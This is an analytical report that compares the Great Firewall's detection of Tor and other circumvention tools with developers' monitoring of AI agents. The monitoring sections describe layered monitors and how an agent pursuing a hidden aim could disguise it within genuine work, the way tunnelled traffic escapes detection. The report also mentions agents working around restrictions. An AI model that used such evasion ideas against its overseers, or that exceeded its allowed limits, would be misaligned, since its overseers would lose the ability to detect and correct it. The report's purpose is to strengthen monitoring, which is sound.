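# What censorship circumvention arms races predict for monitoring capable AI agents

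## Why compare Internet censorship with the monitoring of AI agents?

Internet censorship occurs when a government body disrupts access to online resources it has forbidden. Censorship circumvention means reaching those resources anyway, usually with software that sends a user's traffic through a computer abroad. For more than twenty years, governments have tried to find and block such software, while its makers have tried to keep it hidden. One of the best-documented contests is between the Great Firewall, China's national system for inspecting and blocking Internet traffic, and Tor, a free network that conceals who is talking to whom.

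Companies that build AI models now face a similar problem. An AI agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. Most of what agents do is ordinary work. To find the small part that isn't, developers run monitors, which are models, programs or people that read an agent's actions or reasoning and flag anything suspect. An agent working against its overseers would have good reason to disguise that part as ordinary work. Developers have little history to go on. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published its accounts of monitoring its internal agents only in 2026. Censorship researchers, by contrast, have a long record that includes dates, traffic captures and user counts.

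This report uses "watcher" as a neutral term for the side that inspects and may block, whether a censor or a developer. The "evader" is the side that tries to pass unnoticed, whether the users and makers of circumvention tools or an agent working against its overseers. The comparison is about the structure of the two contests, not the legitimacy of either watcher. A government that keeps its citizens from a newspaper and a company that checks what its own software is doing are not morally alike, nor are the people and programs trying to evade them. But both watchers face the same problem of picking a few disguised items out of many innocent ones.

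### How a circumvention tool works

The simplest way to censor a website is to put its IP address, the number other computers use to find it, on a blocklist. A blocklist permits everything except the items on it. Users usually get around one with a proxy, a server that forwards their traffic to its real destination.

*SoK*, a survey by Tschantz, Afroz and colleagues of how real censors behave, describes three steps in using a circumvention tool. First, the user learns how the tool works, typically from its makers' website, and downloads a program. Next, the user obtains what the program needs to set up a connection, such as a proxy's address and perhaps a password. Finally, the program disguises the user's traffic and sends it to the proxy, which forwards it.

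In *Blocking Circumvention Technologies*, Batke and Edelson describe a reader in China who wants to open *The New York Times*, which China blocks. Normally the reader's computer would first ask the network for the newspaper's numerical address, and that request alone would reveal what the reader was trying to open. With a proxy, the computer sends the request abroad instead. Every packet (a small unit of data) that leaves the country carries the proxy's address, which the censor doesn't recognize. The proxy looks up the newspaper, fetches the front page and sends it back, so the returning packets also appear to come from the proxy. This works as long as the censor doesn't know the address belongs to a proxy.

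The censor's equipment sits at the edge of the national network, an arrangement that Tschantz and colleagues liken to customs inspection at a border. Fifield (2017), in *Threat modeling and circumvention of Internet censorship*, calls it the "border firewall". In Fifield's model, the censor can observe, alter, inject or block any communication inside the country, but it does not control the user's computer. It can send messages to the outside world but cannot control what happens to traffic that has crossed the border.

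The equipment's exact position also affects what a censor can do. All traffic flows through an in-path device, so it can discard packets, but it has to keep up with the full flow or it slows down the whole country's internet traffic. An on-path device monitors passing traffic and can inject forged packets, such as a false instruction to close the connection, but cannot remove real ones. Tschantz and colleagues class the Great Firewall as on-path. Batke and Edelson describe a later Chinese blocking mechanism that did discard packets, which points to in-path equipment, so China evidently has both.

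Fifield describes a censor as essentially a classifier with a blocking mechanism. It decides which communications to stop and then stops them, so an evader can succeed either by escaping detection or by resisting the block. It can detect communications by address (who is at the other end) or by content (what the traffic looks like). A proxy must therefore offer an address that the censor has not blocked, and it must mask both the content and the final destination. In Fifield's experience, detection by address is harder to defeat than detection by content.

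Proxies also change what the censor is looking for. Publishers of forbidden websites keep them in one place and want readers to find them, but proxies are hidden, so the censor has to search for them as well. Most of the history of circumvention is about that search.

### Tor against the Great Firewall

Tor began operating in 2003. It passes each user's traffic through at least three volunteer-run servers, called relays, so that no single relay has the addresses of both ends of the connection. Its designers wanted anonymity and did not originally plan for it to evade censors. But people in censored countries found they could use it as a simple proxy with many entrances.

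China began by blocking Tor's website in 2008. Tor's supporters set up copies of the site at other addresses and sent out the software by email.

The censor made its second move in late 2009, around the sixtieth anniversary of the People's Republic. Tor's software needs to know where the relays are, so the project published a list of them and built the addresses of the servers that distributed it into the program. The censor downloaded the list and blocked both the relays and those servers.

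Tor's developers had anticipated this, and in 2007 they prepared secret relays, called bridges, whose addresses appear on no public list. Ensafi, Fifield and colleagues (2015) explain in *Examining How the Great Firewall Discovers Hidden Circumvention Servers* that the project gave out bridges by email or through a website, a few at a time, and limited how many any one requester could get. Anyone should be able to learn a few bridges, but to learn them all a censor would need many email and IP addresses, or the ability to solve many CAPTCHAs.

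In *Tor in China*, a message of 10 February 2010, Andrew Lewman of the Tor Project told a user that bridges still seemed to work fine and that the censor seemed to refresh its list of public relays about once a quarter (Lewman, 2010). The Tor Project's *March 2010 Progress Report* (2010) said that China appeared to have crawled the website that gave out bridge addresses. By then, most Tor users in China had switched to bridges and the firewall had started to block the more popular ones, according to the Tor Project's blog post *China blocking Tor*. Bridges that people passed on by word of mouth survived for a while, but a user had to know someone who had one.

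Up to this point the censor had blocked a website, copied a public list and then collected a semi-secret one by asking for it, all without needing to analyse disguised traffic. Tschantz and colleagues found more generally that real censors tend to attack the way users discover and set up a channel, while academic research has concentrated on the traffic that later flows through it.

In 2011 the censor began to identify Tor by its traffic. Tor wraps its connections in TLS, the encryption that also protects ordinary secure websites. Before the encryption starts, the user's program sends a list of the ciphers it supports, and Tor's list was unusual enough to serve as a fingerprint that identified its traffic. The firewall began to look for that list using deep packet inspection, which examines a packet's contents as well as its address. Tor's developers gradually made their use of TLS less distinctive.

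Winter and Lindskog's *How the Great Firewall of China is Blocking Tor* recounts that on 4 October 2011 a user reported that even unpublished Tor bridges stopped working within minutes of their first use from China. Because the addresses were unpublished, the censor must have learned them from the connections themselves. It had begun active probing. When a connection looked like Tor, its machines contacted the suspected server, posed as a user and judged the server by its response.

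The developers' more lasting answer to fingerprinting was the pluggable transport, a separate layer that disguises the whole Tor connection and that they can replace without changing the rest of the software. The first, called obfs2, appeared in 2012 as a quick remedy for inspection in Iran. It encrypted everything a second time, so that the connection looked like a stream of random bytes. But each connection began by sending the key, so a censor could try the first few bytes as a key on the next few and see whether something recognisable came out. Its successor, obfs3, fixed this by having the two ends negotiate a key that an observer could not read from the traffic. By watching alone, a censor could then only guess that a suspiciously random stream was Tor, but it could confirm the guess with a probe.

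The next transports, ScrambleSuit and obfs4, aimed to make the probe useless. The user's first message must prove knowledge of a secret specific to that server, which the user receives with the address through a separate channel. A prober that has only the address learns nothing conclusive. These designs were gaining users in 2015, but obfs3 still had more, with about 8,000 people connected at any one time.

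The moves overlapped more than a list of them suggests. Tor had bridges ready two years before it needed them, and the probing began before the first disguised transport was released. The history is also one-sided, because Tschantz and colleagues assembled it from Tor's blog posts, bug reports and documentation. These record what stopped working and when, but cannot show what the censor considered and rejected.

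Researchers disagree somewhat about whether "arms race" is the right name. Tschantz and colleagues use it freely, but Fifield objects to the related picture of a cat-and-mouse game, in which developers release a flawed tool, it becomes popular, censors block it, and the developers start again with another flawed tool. He thinks this cycle comes from a poor understanding of censors and that developers can avoid it. He argues that a tool can keep resisting even after it becomes popular if blocking it would harm the censor enough. He also points out that almost any tool, even a broken one, works while only a few people use it, because no censor has responded yet. Early success is therefore weak evidence that a tool can resist blocking, just as it is weak evidence for an AI monitor that no determined opponent has tried to evade.

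### How developers monitor AI agents

In March 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The monitor is a language model, at the time GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful. It reads the full session, which includes all the agent's inputs and actions, every tool call, and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out while working towards an answer. This gives the monitor far more information than a censor can get from encrypted packets alone.

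The system covered 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic. Most of the rest came from custom or local set-ups that it did not yet cover. The more serious cases went to human reviewers within 30 minutes, which is quick for a review but long enough for an agent to do a lot.

By then, the monitor had found mostly overeagerness, with agents sometimes working around restrictions to finish a user's task. OpenAI had detected no real case of sabotage or scheming, and no sign of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

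The monitor flagged every incident that employees reported independently, as well as others they had not reported. But employees report only what they happen to notice, so this reveals little about how well the monitor would detect an agent that was trying to stay hidden. The monitor is also the same kind of AI model as the agent it watches, so if the models could not be trusted, it might fail to report misbehavior. OpenAI partly addresses this by having several monitors, including older models, read each session. It also expects that, for now, an agent planning to evade the monitor would reveal its plan in its written reasoning.

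By October OpenAI had built a more elaborate system, which *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes in layers. The first layer consists of activation probes, which look for warning signs in the model's internal computations instead of its words. Next come a model that reviews sessions, an agent that investigates, a further stage of automated investigation and, finally, a human response. The order suggests that broad, quick checks come first and narrow, more intensive ones later. The Great Firewall similarly used a quick look at traffic to decide which servers to probe. OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and has red teams (people or models whose job is to find its weaknesses) try to defeat it. These tests partly address the doubt about employee reports, although simulated attacks cover only what their designers think of.

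### Matching the roles

| Role | Internet censorship | Monitoring of AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Watcher | A censor with equipment at the network's edge | A developer with monitors that read agents' sessions |
| Evader | Users and makers of circumvention tools | An agent working against its overseers |
| Channel | A disguised connection to a proxy | The agent's actions, messages and written reasoning |
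| Innocent traffic | Everyday browsing, business and software development | The ordinary work that people give to agents |
| Cost of a wrongful block | Lost productivity, public annoyance | Interrupted work, reviewers' wasted time |

The comparison is inexact in places, most obviously because a developer builds and owns the agent it monitors. In the evader's row, thousands of people were already using Tor from behind firewalls in 2015, but based on OpenAI's evidence from March 2026, an agent that persistently works against its overseers was still a possibility to prepare for.

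The last two rows show why either contest exists. A censor could stop all circumvention by cutting the country off from the Internet, and a developer could stop all misbehaviour by switching its agents off. Neither wants to, because that would also stop valuable innocent traffic. Researchers use the term "collateral damage" for the harm from blocking innocent traffic along with the target, and Fifield treats it as the main thing that makes circumvention possible.

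A watcher can therefore wrongly flag an innocent case, which is a false positive, or let a guilty one through, which is a miss (statisticians call it a false negative). Suppose 10,000 connections cross a border and 100 of them lead to proxies. The censor's test catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 innocent ones. It has 10 misses, and its false positive rate, the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags, is 1 percent. Even at that low rate, 99 of the 189 connections it flags, more than half, are innocent. The arithmetic is the same if the 10,000 are agents' sessions and 100 of them contain something the developer would want to stop.

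The censor can make the test more sensitive. Suppose it now catches 99 of the 100 proxies but flags 5 percent of innocent connections. The censor then wrongly flags 495 connections, five for every proxy it catches. The more closely proxy traffic is disguised as other traffic, the more innocent connections the censor has to flag for each proxy it finds. Fifield describes forcing this tradeoff on the censor as "the core of all circumvention that is based on avoiding detection".

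## How do censors recognise disguised traffic?

A circumvention tool can disguise its traffic in two ways. It can make the traffic look like something the censor permits, such as a video call, which Tschantz and colleagues call "steganography". It can also remove every recognisable feature so that the traffic matches nothing on the censor's list of forbidden traffic, which they call "polymorphism".

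Encryption alone does not hide which protocol is in use. *Network Traffic Obfuscation and Automated Internet Censorship* (Dixon, Ristenpart and Shrimpton, 2016) points out that most encrypted protocols start with unencrypted headers, which identify the protocol and sometimes the program using it. This let the Great Firewall recognise Tor by its list of ciphers. Iran instead checked Tor's security certificates, which expired much sooner than those of commercial websites.

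Designers choose a disguise according to the kind of censor they expect. Making traffic look unlike any known protocol works only against a blocklist, because a censor that permits only familiar traffic will block anything it can't identify. Imitating a familiar protocol is meant to get past that stricter censor too, but it has to be done well.

### Imitating a permitted protocol

In 2012 researchers published three systems that imitated ordinary Internet traffic. SkypeMorph made a Tor connection look like a Skype video call. StegoTorus split Tor traffic across several connections that resembled Skype calls or web browsing. CensorSpoofer sent web pages to the user inside traffic that looked like an Internet phone call from an uninvolved third party.

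Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov argued in *The Parrot is Dead* (2013) that disguising traffic by imitating another protocol is "fundamentally flawed". They listed twelve things an imitation must get right. It must follow the protocol's specification, but a real Skype call also involves side protocols, such as a separate control connection, and what happens on one connection affects the others. The imitation must respond to malformed messages and network congestion as the real program does. Its files need valid internal structure, its packets need typical sizes and timing, and its users should make only a few calls at a time. It must also reproduce any differences in the program's behaviour between countries, and the bugs of one particular version running on one particular operating system. A censor can recognise the imitation from a few discrepancies, sometimes just one.

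When the imitators were run, SkypeMorph failed four of seven passive tests for genuine Skype traffic, and StegoTorus failed six. Their designers had carefully reproduced the sizes and timing of Skype's packets, but neither system opened the control connection that accompanies every real call or included a header field found in every real Skype data packet of the type they imitated. Someone controlling a single Wi-Fi access point could have detected either system from one connection.

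Adding the missing parts would not have been enough. Houmansadr and colleagues considered improved versions with a dummy control connection carrying meaningless data. When they dropped a few packets from a real call, its control connection immediately became busier, presumably because the two ends were renegotiating the video quality. A dummy connection would not change, so a censor could use this test to detect the imitation without ending anyone's genuine call.

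StegoTorus's imitation web server did even worse. Researchers sent it nine kinds of request, and it ignored six of them. When they asked for a page that didn't exist, it reported success. CensorSpoofer had a design flaw that better programming couldn't fix. Its calls appeared to come from someone else's address, so any message a censor sent to that address went to that other party, and CensorSpoofer never received it and couldn't reply.

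"The Parrot Is Dead" concluded that a partial imitation is worse than none. Recognising plain Tor by its traffic patterns takes fairly sophisticated analysis, but an imitation Skype call without a control connection stands out at once, so the disguise could put its users at greater risk.

Dixon and colleagues qualify these findings by noting that nobody was really using the three systems, and that some mismatches were inevitable because most imitators had never tried to copy every aspect of a protocol. A more serious limitation is that Houmansadr and colleagues didn't measure how often genuine traffic would fail their tests.

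In *Seeing through Network-Protocol Obfuscation* (2015), Wang, Dyer and colleagues tried out proposed tests for disguised traffic on nearly a terabyte of traffic, about 14 million connections, captured on their university's networks between 2010 and 2014. One test looked for PDF files with a missing or invalid internal index, because the circumvention tool StegoTorus produced such files. When the researchers checked nearly 11,000 PDFs in the campus traffic, about 43 percent were invalid. Some came from buggy software, and others were fragments, because browsers and PDF viewers often fetch a file in pieces.

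The web server test did much better. Wang and colleagues sent almost the same requests to 9,320 popular websites. Although only 73 sites answered as the standards prescribe, just three answered as StegoTorus did, a false positive rate of 0.03 percent. However, 845 of the sites shared a single pattern of answers. If StegoTorus's developers had copied that pattern, the same test would have flagged about 9 percent of the sites.

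A mismatch helps a censor only if genuine traffic rarely shows it. But a censor can also combine tests that would each flag too much genuine traffic on their own. Tor shipped a tool called FTE (format-transforming encryption), which was designed only to match the patterns that inspection equipment uses to recognise a protocol. It hid encrypted data in the address of a web request, which made the address look unusually random. A test for randomness alone flagged about 4 percent of roughly 10 million genuine addresses. FTE's addresses were also always 239 bytes long, but a test for length alone would have flagged about 15 percent of the genuine addresses. Together, the two tests caught all the FTE traffic and flagged only 264 genuine addresses.

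### Tunnelling through a real one

Houmansadr and colleagues recommended running the real protocol and hiding the forbidden traffic inside it, an approach called tunnelling. One system they cite carries data in the audio or video of real Skype calls, and another carries it in real emails. Kadianakis (2013), writing on a Tor mailing list, reached the same conclusion from their paper and suggested a transport with a real browser at one end and a real web server at the other.

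Tunnelling through a real application is harder to detect than imitating one because there is much less to forge. A tunnel through Skype, for example, runs the real program, which opens its own control connection, reacts normally to lost packets and has all of Skype's bugs. The remaining differences are mostly statistical, such as slightly unusual packet sizes, and censors usually need longer observation and more computing power to find them.

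Meek is the best-known tunnelling transport for Tor. It opens a real encrypted connection to a large cloud service, such as Google's or Amazon's. The censor sees the name of a permitted site, but the encrypted request names a different destination, which forwards the traffic to Tor. A censor that blocked meek by address would also have to block the cloud service.

But the tunnel still has to match the software that people normally use. Wu, Sippe and colleagues note in *How the Great Firewall of China Detects and Blocks Fully Encrypted Traffic* (2023) that makers of censorship equipment have identified meek by details of how it set up its encryption. The traffic inside the tunnel also affects the pattern of messages a censor sees. In ordinary browsing, a short request brings back a long reply. A meek client has to keep checking the server for new data, which produces many small messages.

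Wang and colleagues exploited such differences with decision trees, which are sequences of simple comparisons that a program learns from labelled examples. From only the first 30 packets of each connection, the trees identified 98 percent of meek connections. They wrongly flagged 0.02 percent of campus connections as the Amazon version of meek and 0.006 percent as the Google version. A trained tree needed only 6 to 13 comparisons per connection, few enough for a censor to use it on a lot of traffic.

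The trees worked poorly in environments they weren't trained on, though, because they had learned features of the local environment along with those of the tools. Across all five tools in the study, trees trained and tested on a Linux machine on the campus network caught 99 percent of disguised connections. The same trees caught 52 percent on a Windows machine on a home network. When trees were trained on the Windows machine and tested on the Linux machine, the detection rate was 57 percent and the false positive rate rose to 12 percent.

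When someone visits a secure website through an encrypted proxy, the browser and the website still set up their own encryption through a short exchange of messages, called a TLS handshake, inside the proxy's tunnel. The outer encryption hides the contents of these messages but not necessarily their sizes, order and direction. *Fingerprinting Obfuscated Proxy Traffic with Encapsulated TLS Handshakes* (Xue, Kallitsis and colleagues, 2024) showed that this pattern can reveal a proxy whatever protocol it uses. The researchers tested their classifier inside an Internet provider with more than a million users and detected a range of popular tools while wrongly flagging little other traffic.

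Lantern, which develops a circumvention tool, says in its summary of the study that neither random padding nor extra layers of encryption defeats the method. Merging several connections, from one user or many, into a single stream hides the handshakes better. Lantern has also published a summary of what it describes as internal reading notes from MESA Lab. The notes, if genuine, put the detection rate at 60 to 80 percent for separate connections and 10 to 30 percent for merged ones. A censor can still measure the size of each burst of packets and the number of exchanges in merged traffic.

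Timing can also reveal a proxy. The connection that carries the packets ends at the proxy, while the encrypted session inside it continues to the website. Replies at the two levels therefore take different times to return, and Xue, Stanley and colleagues use this difference as a fingerprint in *The Discriminative Power of Cross-layer RTTs in Fingerprinting Proxy Traffic*. According to a summary in the Circumvention Corpus, a collection of notes on such research, the method detected more than 70 percent of proxy visits to each website at a false positive rate of 1 percent. That false positive rate would be a problem if a censor used the method alone in a country where few connections lead to proxies, but the method might work as a first filter.

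### Looking like nothing known

Transports such as obfs3 and obfs4 look random from the first byte, whereas nearly all ordinary protocols, even encrypted ones, begin with something structured. Wang and colleagues point out that censors can therefore recognise these transports by their lack of structure.

Their test examined the first packet the user's computer sent. It divided the contents into blocks of eight bytes, calculated each block's entropy (a measure of how evenly its values are spread) and compared the results with those expected from random data. It also required the packet to be at least 149 bytes long, the minimum length of an obfs4 opening message. The test caught every obfs3 and obfs4 connection in the sample. Without the length requirement, it would also have flagged about 23 percent of the sample's ordinary TLS connections.

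On the campus traffic, the test wrongly flagged between 0.24 and 0.33 percent of connections, about 36,000 in all. Nearly 10,000 of these were ordinary web connections, which went to just 357 servers. One video-streaming protocol always opens with 1,536 random bytes, so the test flagged it every time. Wang and colleagues suggested that a censor could reduce such errors by exempting known protocols or probing the flagged servers.

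Philipp Winter, who had co-written the early study of China's probing of Tor, doubted that the campus data could support such conclusions. On a Tor mailing list, Winter (2015) pointed out that one of the captures dated from 2010 and that a whole country's traffic would contain more file sharing, along with popular sites and applications that the campus data might lack. The objection was fair because a false positive rate depends as much on the innocent traffic as on the test. But by 2019 the Great Firewall was using the same basic idea, choosing which servers to probe by the length and entropy of the first packet.

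On 6 November 2021, users in China began to report that their proxies had stopped working. The firewall was now blocking fully encrypted connections in real time, using only what it observed in the traffic. The blocking affected Shadowsocks and VMess, two protocols popular in China, as well as obfs4. The secret that protected an obfs4 server against probes did not help, because the firewall no longer needed to contact the server.

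Wu and colleagues worked out the firewall's rules by sending constructed packets from machines in China to machines in the United States. They sent each packet up to 25 times, since the firewall acted on only a sample of connections, and watched for later connections to fail. They found five rules, each describing traffic that is probably not fully encrypted. The firewall checks the first packet of data from the user's side, allows the connection to continue if the packet fits any of the five, and may block it otherwise.

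| What the firewall checks in the first packet | The connection may continue if |
|---|---|
| Set bits (ones) per byte | The average is 3.4 or less, or 4.6 or more |
| Opening characters | At least the first six bytes are printable |
| Share of printable characters | More than half of all the bytes are printable |
| Longest run of printable characters | More than 20 printable bytes come in a row |
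| Protocol fingerprint | The opening bytes match TLS or HTTP, the protocol of ordinary web pages |

The rule about set bits is a crude test for randomness. In encrypted data, about four of the eight bits in each byte are set to one, on average. Ordinary messages tend to have fewer ones because they contain plain text or stretches of zeros. The message Google's Chrome browser sends to open a TLS connection averaged 1.56 ones per byte.

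To find this rule, Wu and colleagues tested 256 packets, each a single byte value repeated 100 times. The firewall blocked forty of them, all made from bytes with exactly four ones. Packets that repeated a byte with seven ones or a byte with a single one got through, but a packet that alternated between those two bytes was blocked, so the firewall was evidently averaging the number of ones per byte. The researchers found the cut-off points by testing 50-byte strings containing 0 to 400 ones.

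But only 40 of the 70 byte values with exactly four ones had triggered blocking. The other 30 were all printable characters, meaning the letters, digits, punctuation marks and space of English text. This led the researchers to the three printable-character rules, which presumably exempt protocols that people can read. For example, the rule about the first six bytes exempts email and file transfer, since both open with readable text. The rule about long runs exempts a packet that is mostly unreadable but contains one readable passage. Strings of Chinese characters in two common encodings all triggered blocking, however, perhaps because packets rarely open with Chinese text or because checking for it is complicated.

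The fingerprint rule exempts a connection if its first three bytes look like the start of a TLS message, or if it opens with a common web command such as GET followed by a space. Most such traffic would pass one of the other rules anyway. Wu and colleagues suspect the rule is a shortcut that lets the firewall dismiss most of its traffic without counting anything.

A packet of 100 random bytes has 800 bits, each with an even chance of being a one, so it contains 400 ones on average, or 4.0 per byte. The standard deviation is √(800 × ½ × ½), or about 14.1 ones, which is 0.14 per byte. The cut-offs at 3.4 and 4.6 are each 0.6 from the average, more than four standard deviations, so only about one random packet in 40,000 would fall outside the blocked band.

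A random packet could also pass one of the other rules by chance. Of the 256 possible byte values, 95 are printable characters, so the chance that the first six bytes are all printable is (95/256)⁶, or about 0.26 percent. The chance that more than half of the bytes in a 100-byte packet are printable is about 0.3 percent. The remaining two rules add almost nothing, so more than 99 percent of random 100-byte packets could be blocked. The calculation doesn't depend on the details of Shadowsocks, VMess or obfs4, so one set of rules could catch all three.

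Wu and colleagues checked their reconstruction against 1.7 billion connections at an American university. They collected 442,928 different openings that the firewall should block under their rules, added random data and sent them past the real firewall. Only one got through, and it revealed a further variant of the TLS exemption. The reconstruction therefore seems close to complete, at least for traffic like that university's.

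These rules were crude. They would have blocked about 0.6 percent of the university's ordinary connections if the firewall had applied them to everything, and tool makers soon found ways to make their traffic qualify for an exemption. But counting the bits in one packet takes very little computation, and for a while it disabled several of the most popular circumvention tools in China.

### What real censors bother to check

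The 2021 detector fits a pattern that Tschantz and colleagues described five years earlier. They compared the attacks that censors had carried out, mostly against Tor, with the attacks that researchers used to evaluate new tools, and found three gaps between them.

Censors target discovery and set-up more than the later traffic that researchers tend to study. Tschantz and colleagues suggest this is because the set-up looks much the same for every user of a tool, whereas later traffic depends on what each person is doing. A censor that examines only the set-up can decide quickly and doesn't have to store much.

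Censors also prefer tests that use few resources. They look for a telltale value in passing traffic, or they send a separate probe to a suspected server. Researchers have focused more on complex statistics and on attacks that alter a live connection, such as dropping packets from a Skype call to see what happens. Five of the 37 kinds of attack that Tschantz and colleagues found in research papers required such interference. None of the real attacks did, presumably because a censor would have to alter traffic at the full speed of the network.

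Real censors' tests also differ from many in research papers in how they fail when the censor's equipment misses a packet. Some tests look for something that only a circumvention tool sends, such as Tor's unusual list of ciphers. If the equipment misses that packet, the tool escapes detection. Other tests look for the absence of something that genuine traffic contains, such as Skype's control messages, so a missed packet makes a genuine call look fake and the censor blocks an innocent user. Real censors tended to use tests of the first kind, while many of the tests in research papers, including several from *The Parrot is Dead*, could block genuine users.

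The survey may undercount sophisticated methods, because simple ones are easier to diagnose and in several incidents nobody worked out how the censor had recognised the traffic. It also ends in 2015. Still, the Great Firewall's major new detector in 2021 read only one packet per connection, counted a few things in it and let the connection through if the packet fitted any of five simple descriptions. It was more ambitious than the earlier attacks in targeting a whole class of tools at once.

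### Cheap tests for AI agents

A developer could do the equivalent by running checks that need little compute on every agent session to look for departures from ordinary work. These might cover which tools the agent used, which files it opened, how much data it moved and whether its account of the task matches the logs. The censorship record suggests that such checks would catch a good deal of misbehaviour, including kinds nobody had described in advance. The developer could then reserve monitors that need more compute for doubtful cases, as OpenAI seems to do in its layered system.

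The argument against imitation applies only partly to AI agents. An agent that only pretended to do a task would have to produce all the side effects of doing it, and the developer could compare them with those of real work. But an agent usually does do the task. If it also pursued a hidden aim, it would resemble tunnelled traffic more than imitated traffic, because the work around the hidden part would be genuine. Most of the crude mismatches would then disappear, leaving the developer with subtler signs, such as steps that the task didn't need. Xue's work on nested handshakes is encouraging because it shows that hidden traffic can change the observable pattern of the connection carrying it, even when the contents are unreadable. However, no test can distinguish two kinds of behaviour that look exactly alike.

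These checks depend on knowing what ordinary work looks like, which is easy to get wrong. Wang and colleagues found that some genuine PDFs are invalid and some genuine web servers don't follow the standards, contrary to reasonable assumptions. Ordinary agent sessions are probably just as messy, with failed commands, abandoned attempts and files opened for no obvious reason. A developer is in a better position than the censorship researchers were, because it can keep complete logs of its own agents, whereas they had to treat one campus's traffic as representative of a country's. But if some of the logged sessions contain misbehaviour that nobody noticed, the checks will treat it as normal.

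Ordinary work also changes whenever the developer releases a new model, adds a tool or takes on a new kind of customer. Wang's classifiers went from catching 99 percent of disguised connections to about half when only the operating system and network changed. A developer should expect similar drops and retest its checks on fresh, carefully reviewed sessions after each change.

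## Why do censors test suspects as well as watch them?

Watching often leaves a censor with only a suspicion, which it can check by active probing. The Great Firewall began to use active probing against Tor in 2011. Lantern's *Active probing*, an index of research on the subject, notes that Iran and Russia now use it too.

Ensafi and colleagues point out that if a censor probes suspected servers before blocking them, the passive test that picks the suspects can be inaccurate, because a wrong guess doesn't yet cut anyone off. To probe a server, the censor connects to it using the circumvention tool's own protocol. If the server answers in that protocol, the censor blocks it. An ordinary web or mail server can't interpret the request and will return an error or close the connection, so the censor leaves it alone.

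### Two weak tests in sequence

Suppose again that 100 of 10,000 connections lead to proxies, and that each connection goes to a different server. A sensitive passive test flags 99 of the proxies and 5 percent of the 9,900 innocent servers. The censor also has a probe that correctly identifies 95 percent of proxies but wrongly flags 2 percent of innocent servers.

| Method | Proxies blocked | Innocent servers blocked | Probes sent |
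|---|---|---|---|
| Passive test alone | 99 | 495 | 0 |
| Probe alone | 95 | 198 | 10,000 |
| Passive test, then probe | 94 | 10 | 594 |

Neither test is accurate enough alone, but the censor now blocks an innocent server only if it fails both. The false positive rates multiply, so 5 percent of 2 percent gives 0.1 percent, or about 10 servers. In exchange, the censor misses five proxies and has to send a few hundred probes.

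The multiplication is valid only if the two tests' errors are unrelated. If servers with odd-looking traffic also tended to answer probes oddly, more than 10 innocent servers would fail both tests. A probe makes a good second test because it examines how the server behaves, while the passive test examines what the traffic looks like.

The arrangement also has a weakness, because a proxy that evades the passive test never receives a probe. Wu and colleagues found that by 2022 the firewall used the same traffic analysis as its 2021 passive detector, plus some rules about packet length, to choose probe targets. A tool that changed its first packet to avoid the detector therefore also avoided the probes.

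### Finding Tor's hidden bridges

Ensafi and colleagues set up Tor bridges that no real user knew about, connected to them from China and waited for the censor to probe them. In one three-month experiment that began in December 2014, six clients on two Chinese networks each used their own bridge in Amazon's cloud. Nine more bridges, which nobody in China contacted, served as a control so that the researchers could tell the censor's probes from the random scanning that any server attracts.

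For a quicker experiment, they made one bridge in France look like hundreds by having it accept connections on about 600 ports, the numbered entrances to a computer. They then connected to each port from China. The firewall blocks each combination of address and port separately, so it treated every port as a separate bridge. The bridge received 622 probing connections, with a median delay of 552 milliseconds. In 2011 another researcher had seen probes arrive in batches every 15 minutes. By 2015 the censor was mostly probing in real time, although some probes still took more than a minute to arrive. About 12 hours later, more probes came to the same ports, presumably to check whether the bridges were still running.

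Blocking the probers' addresses doesn't protect a server. The researchers collected 16,083 addresses, many from the logs of a server one of them had run for years, and 95 percent of those in the logs appeared only once. When they scanned some of the addresses, none responded at first, but hours later many seemed to belong to ordinary home computers.

But the disguise had flaws. Patterns in the probes' sequence numbers and timestamps showed that a handful of programs controlled the thousands of addresses. The probes for Tor also used a handshake that Tor had replaced in 2011, so a careful server operator could have told them apart from users with up-to-date software.

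Probing didn't always lead to blocking. Connections to plain Tor bridges failed 88 to 98 percent of the time, but connections using obfs2 and obfs3 succeeded 86 to 98 percent of the time, even though the firewall had probes for both. This surprised the researchers, who had no firm explanation.

### Replaying a genuine user's message

Shadowsocks is harder to probe. Users typically install it on a rented server and choose a password, and the server ignores anyone who can't show they know it. In May 2019 the firewall began using a two-stage system against Shadowsocks.

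*How China Detects and Blocks Shadowsocks* (2020) describes experiments on this system in which researchers connected from China to their own servers in Britain and the United States. In total, they recorded 51,837 probes from 12,300 addresses.

According to Lantern's summary, one packet of suspicious length and entropy was enough to trigger the probing. A packet with an entropy of 7.2 bits per byte, close to the maximum of 8, was nearly four times as likely to lead to a replay as one with an entropy of 3.0.

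Five of the seven types of probe were replays. The censor recorded a genuine user's first packet and later sent it to the server again, unchanged or with a few bytes altered. The user's program had encrypted that packet with the correct password, so the censor could present a valid message without knowing the password. A server that kept no record of earlier connections might accept it. More than 20 percent of first replays arrived within a second, and the censor replayed one packet 47 times.

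The other two types contained random data. One was always 221 bytes long, and the other came in groups of three consecutive lengths, such as 48, 49 and 50 bytes. Common Shadowsocks servers wait for 50 bytes before they check the password, so the censor was probably looking for the exact length at which a server's reaction changed.

Lantern reports that the censor also sent three of the replay types only after a server had responded to the simpler replays, and never sent them to servers with replay protection. Holding back these more specialised probes saves effort and gives tool makers fewer chances to study them.

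People seem to have decided when to act on the results of the probes. The preliminary version of *How China Detects and Blocks Shadowsocks* suggests that human operators increased blocking at politically sensitive times. In a timeline by Wu and colleagues, probing starts in May 2019, but intensive blocking doesn't start until 16 September, two weeks before the seventieth anniversary of the People's Republic. A server could therefore work for months after the censor had identified it, and its users might have taken this to mean they were safe.

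Shadowsocks developers responded by rejecting replays and making servers react the same way to every faulty message. Users in China could then connect reliably from September 2020 until censors deployed the passive detector in November 2021.

### When silence gives a server away

An obfs4 server does not reply to probes from anyone who lacks its secret. In *Detecting Probe-resistant Proxies*, Frolov, Wampler and Wustrow (2020) asked whether that silence might itself be suspicious.

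Researchers sent 13 probes to each of more than 400,000 endpoints (combinations of an address and a port) that had recently sent data through a university network. The probes included a web request, the opening of an encrypted connection, queries meant for industrial equipment and varying amounts of random data. Ninety-four percent of the endpoints returned some data to at least one probe. None of the five kinds of proxy in the study did, so ruling out every endpoint that replied left about 26,000 candidates.

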